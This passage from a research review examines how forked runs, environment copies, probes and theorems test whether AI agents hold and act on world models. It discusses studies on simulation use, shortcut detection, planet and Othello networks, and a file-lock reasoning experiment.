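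If GLM-4.5-Air memorised its training problems, its predictions on them are a poor guide to how well it predicts the output of new programs. The run is therefore weak evidence that an agent can understand its tools and still act badly. Forks from unseen problems would help to settle this, because overfitting would be an unlikely explanation if the model still predicted new outputs well after its scores had dropped.

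### Giving agents the true results

When predictions don't help, the predictor may be inaccurate or the agent may use the predictions badly. Researchers can rule out inaccuracy by giving the agent real outcomes instead.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, did this for four tasks, including Sokoban and robot manipulation. At each step, an agent could either act or try an action in an exact copy of the environment. The table shows five of the nine models, with success rates averaged over the tasks:

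| Model | Success without the copy | Success with the copy | Tasks in which the model used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the copy, two did slightly better and one did the same. When the researchers required agents to simulate before acting, average success fell further on every task. Many agents kept revising their plans without making progress. Agents that simulated more often also failed more often, but simulating may not have caused the failures, because agents are likely to simulate more on tasks they find hard.

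Part of the loss may come from the test's step limit. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, simulated and real steps count towards the same limit, so an agent that simulates has fewer real actions left. The two models that improved, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, were also among the newest in the study, so agents released since then may use simulations better.

The computer-use study that copied whole virtual machines allowed for this, because its simulated steps didn't use up the agent's real ones. Nguyen and colleagues varied what the judging model saw when it chose between the three proposed actions: no outcomes, written predictions of them, or the real screenshots from the copies. The judge was the same model that proposed the actions, with different instructions. Some agents also had a tutorial for the task. These are success rates for Qwen3-VL-32B on 360 desktop tasks, looking two steps ahead:

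| What the judge saw | No tutorial, 15 steps | No tutorial, 50 steps | Tutorial, 15 steps | Tutorial, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 43.8% | 47.4% | 51.7% | 57.4% |
| Actions and predicted results | 44.9% | 49.4% | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Actions and real results | 48.0% | 50.6% | 51.6% | 57.7% |

Real results added 3 to 4 points when the judge had no tutorial. With a tutorial, they made no significant difference, and this held for two other models and for looking one or three steps ahead. On a set of scientific software tasks, where the agents knew the programs less well, adding real results to the tutorial gained at most about 2 points, which was also not significant. The tutorials themselves added 8 to 10 points in the table above. The judge could often find the right action in the tutorial, so looking ahead provided little new information. Real results helped in some tasks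 where the tutorial left out a step and the effect of an action was obvious on screen.

This design lets researchers measure how much a perfect screen predictor would help without building one. Such a predictor would give the judge the same screenshots that the copied machines produced, apart from rare random differences, so the real screenshots can stand in for its predictions. If real screenshots add about 4 points for a given agent, judge and set of tasks, researchers can't expect more accurate predictions to add more than about 4.

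The limit applies only to that setting. A stronger judge might get more out of the same screenshots, and looking further ahead might reveal more. The limit also doesn't cover outcome prediction, where a predictor could report which of the three actions would lead to success, so the judge wouldn't have to work it out from a screenshot. The failures suggest that this could matter. Nguyen and colleagues had another model classify 2,116 failed runs in which the judge had seen real results. The most common problem was that the agent didn't recognise whether the task was finished, and the second most common was that the judge didn't see which action made progress.

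An agent may also gain more from better ranking of its possible actions than from predictions of their outcomes. In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rank actions on Android phones without predicting screens. It raised task success by 5.8 to 16.4 points, depending on which model proposed the actions, and did better than using a world model to look ahead. On unfamiliar apps, every method that used predictions did worse than choosing actions by the proposing model's confidence.

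Tang and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure a world model's decision value, which is how much its predictions improve on the actions a strong judge would choose without them. Forks suit this measurement because the evaluator knows how each candidate action turns out. In the database example, a perfect forecast gains 20 points for a judge that would have picked C, but nothing for one that already picks A.

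## What the scores show about world models and understanding

It takes several steps to get from a high score on forks to the claim that an agent understands its environment. Suppose an agent has scored well on forked runs of database repairs. The claims, from the weakest to the strongest, are:

1. It predicts the results of the tested branches well.
2. No shortcut explains its success.
3. It would do as well with actions and database states that the evaluator didn't test.
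4. It has an internal model of the database, and its predictions come from that model.
5. It uses the same model when it chooses its own actions.
6. All this amounts to understanding the database.

Accurate restorations, repeated continuations and forks from many separate runs support the first claim. Giving every step a known chance of selection answers the possible objection that the evaluator picked unusual forks. The remaining claims need other kinds of evidence.

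### Shortcuts that nobody has thought of

Within-fork controls can expose a predictor that ignores the action, but an evaluator can rule out a shortcut only after thinking of it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example based on Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a model has to output a legal next move. A model that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but its move is illegal only if the chosen column is already full. With 1,000 rows, its moves are legal on more than 99% of possible boards.

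Longer tests reveal this model's flaws. Two boards with different piles of discs allow the same moves until a column fills up, so only a long enough sequence of moves can distinguish them. Short predictions from forks have the same limitation. If a command silently deletes a backup, the next terminal output won't reflect the deletion, so we can test whether the predictor accounted for it only by having it predict a later event, such as the result of trying to restore the backup.

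Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea. Their compression test takes two histories that end in the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both, whereas a forked test takes one history and varies the action. Their distinction test takes two histories that end in different states and checks whether the model correctly identifies the continuations that are possible from one state but not the other.

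The researchers tried the tests on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, after training them on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes in Manhattan. Nearly all the turns these models generated were legal, and the models usually found the shortest route. But they did badly on the new tests. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' output contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The models' routes also broke down when detours were introduced. A detour is an action the model wouldn't have chosen, so forks with unusual actions could have revealed the same weakness. These were small models trained for one task, so the results don't show that today's general-purpose agents have the same fault.

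### What one agent's data can identify

Whether a predictor would do well on untested actions depends partly on what it has a model of. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish three models that someone could build from the same history:

- An environment model predicts observations, given any future actions. What will the terminal show if somebody runs the repair script twice?
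- An agent model predicts actions, given any future observations. What will the agent do if the script reports an error?
- A joint model predicts what this agent and this environment will produce together. How will this run continue?

A log records the joint process of agent and environment, so a predictor can fit it well without a full environment model. In an example by Baltieri and colleagues, the environment contains a hidden bit. One action replaces the bit with the result of a coin toss, another keeps it, and after either action the agent gets a noisy reading. If each reading is right 80% of the time, the chance that the bit is 1 is 80% after one reading of 1, 94% if the agent keeps the bit and reads 1 again, and 98.5% after a third such reading. A full environment model has to track infinitely many levels of confidence, because an agent could keep the bit for any number of steps. But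 the agent in the example never keeps it more than twice before tossing again, and a model of the joint process needs only five states.

The researchers also define a restricted environment model, which covers only the actions this agent might take and returns a failure symbol for any other. They prove that the joint model determines the restricted one, but in general it doesn't determine the full environment model. For example, this agent's logs would look the same if keeping the bit for a third step always flipped it. If an agent always does the same thing in the same situation, the restricted model covers only one action at each point.

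Forks add actions missing from the original trajectories, but only those the evaluator tries. If the original agent continues each branch, the forks cover one unusual action followed by the agent's usual behaviour, not two unusual actions in a row. The evaluator can't test every case, but can draw actions and states at random from a defined range. A good score is then evidence about the whole range, while claims beyond it require tests outside it.

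### Changing the environment after learning

WorldTest, a procedure by Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, goes outside the original range by changing the environment or the task between learning and testing:

1. The evaluator tells the agent what kind of test to expect, but not its details.
2. The agent explores an environment without any goal or reward, and may reset it to the start at any time.
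3. When the agent chooses to move on, the evaluator gives it a modified version of the environment with an explicit objective.
4. The score depends only on what the agent does there, so people can take the same test.

The researchers' benchmark, AutumnBench, applies this to 43 small grid worlds, such as a simulation of growing plants. Each world has three tasks: identifying the hidden part of a picture from six options, noticing when one of the world's rules changes, and reaching a target arrangement. Noticing a changed rule is close to answering a counterfactual question, since the agent has to know what the old rule would have produced.

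A group of 517 people outscored five AI models in every world and on all three kinds of task. However, the comparison favours the people, because each model tried each problem once, while the human score was the 80th percentile of 20 people's attempts. On a task with a yes-or-no result, the human score would be perfect even if only five of the 20 succeeded.

The differences in how people and models explored are more informative. People reset every world at least once, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43. After a reset, people also repeated much more of what they had just done. Repeating actions after a reset resembles a forked test, but the study doesn't establish that resetting caused the higher scores. The models also tended to keep using rules they had inferred even after noticing evidence against those rules. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may explore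 much better.

In one kind of environment, an agent can check its predictions for all untested cases with a single question. In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) had agents work out a hidden automaton, a simple machine that reads a string of letters and accepts or rejects it. For example, a two-state machine can accept all strings with an even number of a's and reject all others. The agent can ask whether the machine accepts a particular string, or propose a complete machine and ask whether it is correct. A correct proposal gives the right answer for every possible string.

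Success fell sharply as the automata grew. Reasoning models did much better than other models, but they still planned their questions poorly, failed to combine the evidence, or proposed machines that didn't fit it. Classic algorithms for this problem were more reliable and needed fewer questions. The test can check all cases only because the machine is finite and deterministic and the evaluator knows exactly how it works.

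### Whether the predictions come from an internal model

Accurate predictions could come from one compact model or from a collection of separate rules. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, try to tell these apart by looking at what a trained network learns next. Their inductive-bias probe trains the network further on a few examples of a new question whose answer depends only on the true state, and repeats this for many such questions. If the network organises its knowledge by state, it should give the same answer to two inputs that lead to the same state, and often different answers to inputs that lead to different states. The second check is needed because a network that always gives the same answer would pass the first.

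The researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and it did badly. When they searched for a formula for its predicted forces, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which doesn't include distance. A control model that received the true state produced Newton's law every time.

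The researchers found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Networks that had learned to predict legal moves tended to treat two different boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers then trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The network had learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict legal moves.

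The network's design may explain such failures. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the planet experiment. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 numbered bins, with no information about which bins were close together in space. It learned the spacing only partly, and without accurate distances it couldn't compute gravity. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that the network would tolerate small errors. Their network fitted ellipses to the orbits, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did in the 17th century. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces.

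Both kinds of network can predict an undisturbed orbit, so accuracy on such orbits can't show which kind a researcher has. A fork in which something knocks the planet off course could. A network that continues the old ellipse will be wrong until it has seen enough of the new one, while a network that works out forces from the last few positions will need much less new information.

Researchers can also examine the network's activations, but finding information there doesn't show that the predictions depend on it. The taxi models' activations appeared to encode the current location, although the map implied by their routes was incoherent. Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the internal representation and checking that the predictions change as they would if the state itself had changed.

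### The Richens theorem

There is also a mathematical argument that a sufficiently capable agent must have a world model, whatever its design. The theorem introduced earlier, by Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
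- The agent sees the full state, and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
- Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or either-or choices between such sequences.
- On every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate that an outsider derives from the agent's choices, then for n greater than 1

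|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

An agent's choices can reveal a probability. Suppose a repair script works 80% of the time. The agent has to run it ten times from the same state, and its first action commits it to a bet that the script will work either more than k times or at most k times. For k = 7, "more than 7" wins 68% of the time, so a good agent picks that. For k = 8, "at most 8" wins 62% of the time, so it switches. From the switch between 7 and 8, the outsider can infer that the script works about eight times in ten, although the agent never gives a number.

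For a transition with a probability of 50% and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 24 percentage points of the truth if n = 11, and within 7.5 points if n = 101. With δ = 0.5, the bound for n = 101 is still only 10 points, so an agent that can pursue long goals must encode fairly accurate probabilities even if it often fails. The bound tells us less about rare transitions. For a transition with a probability of 1%, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound is 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned that the transition can happen.

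Richens and colleagues also tested the method in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error.

The theorem doesn't cover environments with hidden state, which include most software and web tasks. It also doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results, because the same policy can be optimal for them whatever the transition probabilities are. The researchers stress that they prove only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

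*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to hidden state and to agents that choose partly at random, if δ is below 0.5. The goals in this version refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. After the first action, the agent can also do as well as possible by moving at random, because there is no penalty for being slow. All the knowledge the proof recovers therefore comes from the first choice. Cifuentes notes that an agent wouldn't need to know the underlying environment if the goals referred only to its observations, and that a time penalty might make the result false.

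These proofs also rely on telling the agent its task. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) explains that earlier work recovers the world model by changing the stated task or domain and watching how the policy changes. If an agent has to infer its situation from experience, any information about the world must be in its memory.

The theorem assumes that an agent succeeds at many goals, so a high score for predicting forks isn't enough to apply it. But the theorem's method could complement a forked test. If an agent says that a script works 40% of the time but bets as if it worked 80%, its stated forecasts don't reflect the information that guides its choices.

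### Whether the agent acts on its model

An agent may predict outcomes well when asked but not use those predictions to choose its actions. Some of the agents that Qian and colleagues studied seldom consulted even an exact copy of their environment. Researchers can test what an agent relies on by changing the information it is supposed to be using and checking whether its action changes.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, did this with two small language models. The agent has to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. Now and then, a background job announces that it has switched a file's lock, but not whether the file is now locked, so the agent has to work this out from the history. The researchers wrote pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. They had the agent reason about each history and then swapped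 the two pieces of reasoning. These are the numbers of pairs in which the agent moved the file, when its lock hadn't changed since the start:

| History and reasoning | Qwen3-8B, 114 pairs | Qwen3.5-9B, 104 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| File unlocked, agent's own reasoning | 45 | 41 |
| File locked, agent's own reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| File locked, reasoning written for the unlocked file | 43 | 41 |

The agents followed the written reasoning even when it contradicted the history. With the reasoning held fixed, there were at most two pairs in which changing the history affected whether the agent moved the file. When the file's lock had switched once before the decision, Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, but the swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

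Giving a model the correct state did not ensure safe actions, and its correct state predictions can be a poor guide to what it will do. When the researchers replaced the agent's reasoning with an accurate table of all the locks, 32% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with 6% when it used its own reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 16% and 4%. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved files that the history listed as locked, with no change since. Yet when asked about files whose status hadn't changed, it distinguished locked from unlocked almost perfectly.

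An evaluator could try a similar swap with forecasts, replacing the agent's 80% forecast for action A in the database example with 20% and checking whether it stops choosing A. Even if it does, the agent may simply be obeying whatever text it receives, and its own forecasts may not normally guide it. Controls can partly address this problem. In the lock experiment, neither filler text of the same length nor fluent reasoning about a different episode reduced violations.

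*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) uses a wider set of such controls. A model picks one of six actions, such as choosing option A or deferring, and one piece of information in the prompt determines the right answer. Qwen2.5-32B was right 99.8% of the time with that information and 3.7% without it. In another experiment, two models were right every time when they received only the decisive information, but it included the code for the correct action, so the models didn't have to work out any consequences. One of them, GPT-5.4-mini, also followed the information in 96% of cases when it came from an unrelated event.

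Adding Jia's measure to a statistical model improved predictions of whether a language model would find the right file to edit on 300 software issues, raising the AUROC from 0.873 to 0.935. Jia's results show which information controls an agent's action, but they can't show that the agent has an internal world model. Jia doesn't treat any of them as evidence about a model's hidden mechanism.

### Whether competence is understanding

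If all these claims hold for the database agent, whether it understands the database depends on what understanding is. Warrier and colleagues equate a world model with flexible, predictive and counterfactual understanding, and test it by what an agent can do. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities with limited error. On a view like theirs, forks measure part of understanding directly, and the remaining question is how wide a range of actions and states the agent can handle.

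Other researchers think understanding requires more than accurate prediction. In the planet study, Vafa and colleagues point out that Kepler's model could predict orbits almost perfectly but couldn't explain why planets follow ellipses or solve other kinds of problem, while Newton's laws could do both. Liu and colleagues likewise want a world model to capture the simple mechanisms that cause events. In their view, a predictor made up of many unrelated rules could score perfectly on forks without understanding anything.

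In the extreme case, a table listing the correct result of every possible branch would pass any forked test just by looking up answers. Defenders of the competence view can reply that nobody could build such a table for a realistic environment. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, a single fork point has 10²⁰ branches. A predictor of practical size that gets them all right must be using some regularity in the environment. But that regularity may differ from the one a scientist would choose, as it did in the Othello networks that grouped boards by legal moves.

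The stricter view requires an explanation, which is hard to test for. When Vafa and colleagues checked whether their network could learn forces, they were testing its competence on a wider range of questions, which the competence view can also include. For example, an evaluator could ask what the repair script would do if it lost access to the error log. A predictor that has learned only that the script usually works would have no basis for an answer.

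So in practice, the two views disagree more about what to conclude when an agent passes every test than about which tests to run. Liu and colleagues would still want to find the mechanism represented inside the model. For current agents, stating the range of actions and states on which an agent has succeeded is more informative than saying that it understands its environment.

### What a low score can hide

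A model with the relevant knowledge may still score low if it needs a different prompt or time to reason. In the lock experiment, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts broke the rule when it answered directly, compared with 1.4–2.3% when it could reason first. When a lock's current value differed from the last one given in the history, the model's direct answers were worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.28. With reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.77. An evaluator who allowed only direct answers might conclude that the model couldn't keep track of changes.

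The format of a test can also affect scores. In AutumnBench, people watched a moving picture, while the AI models received each frame as lists of colour names. The models' scores also varied with the wording of the prompt, but stayed well below the human score in every version.

Sometimes an agent has the knowledge but can't plan well enough to show it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method would underestimate what such an agent knows, and that examining its activations might reveal more. In other cases, the score is close to the noise ceiling, so no predictor could have done much better.

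An evaluator can separate ignorance from these other causes by giving the same test to a solver that has the relevant knowledge. The control model in the planet study served as this solver, and its success showed that the forces were predictable from the true state. Warrier and colleagues included a baseline agent with access to the programs that define their grid worlds. For forks, the evaluator can rerun each branch in another restored copy and submit the result as a prediction, in the same format the model must use. If that prediction also scores badly, the low score is due more to the randomness of the environment or the scoring rule than to the model.
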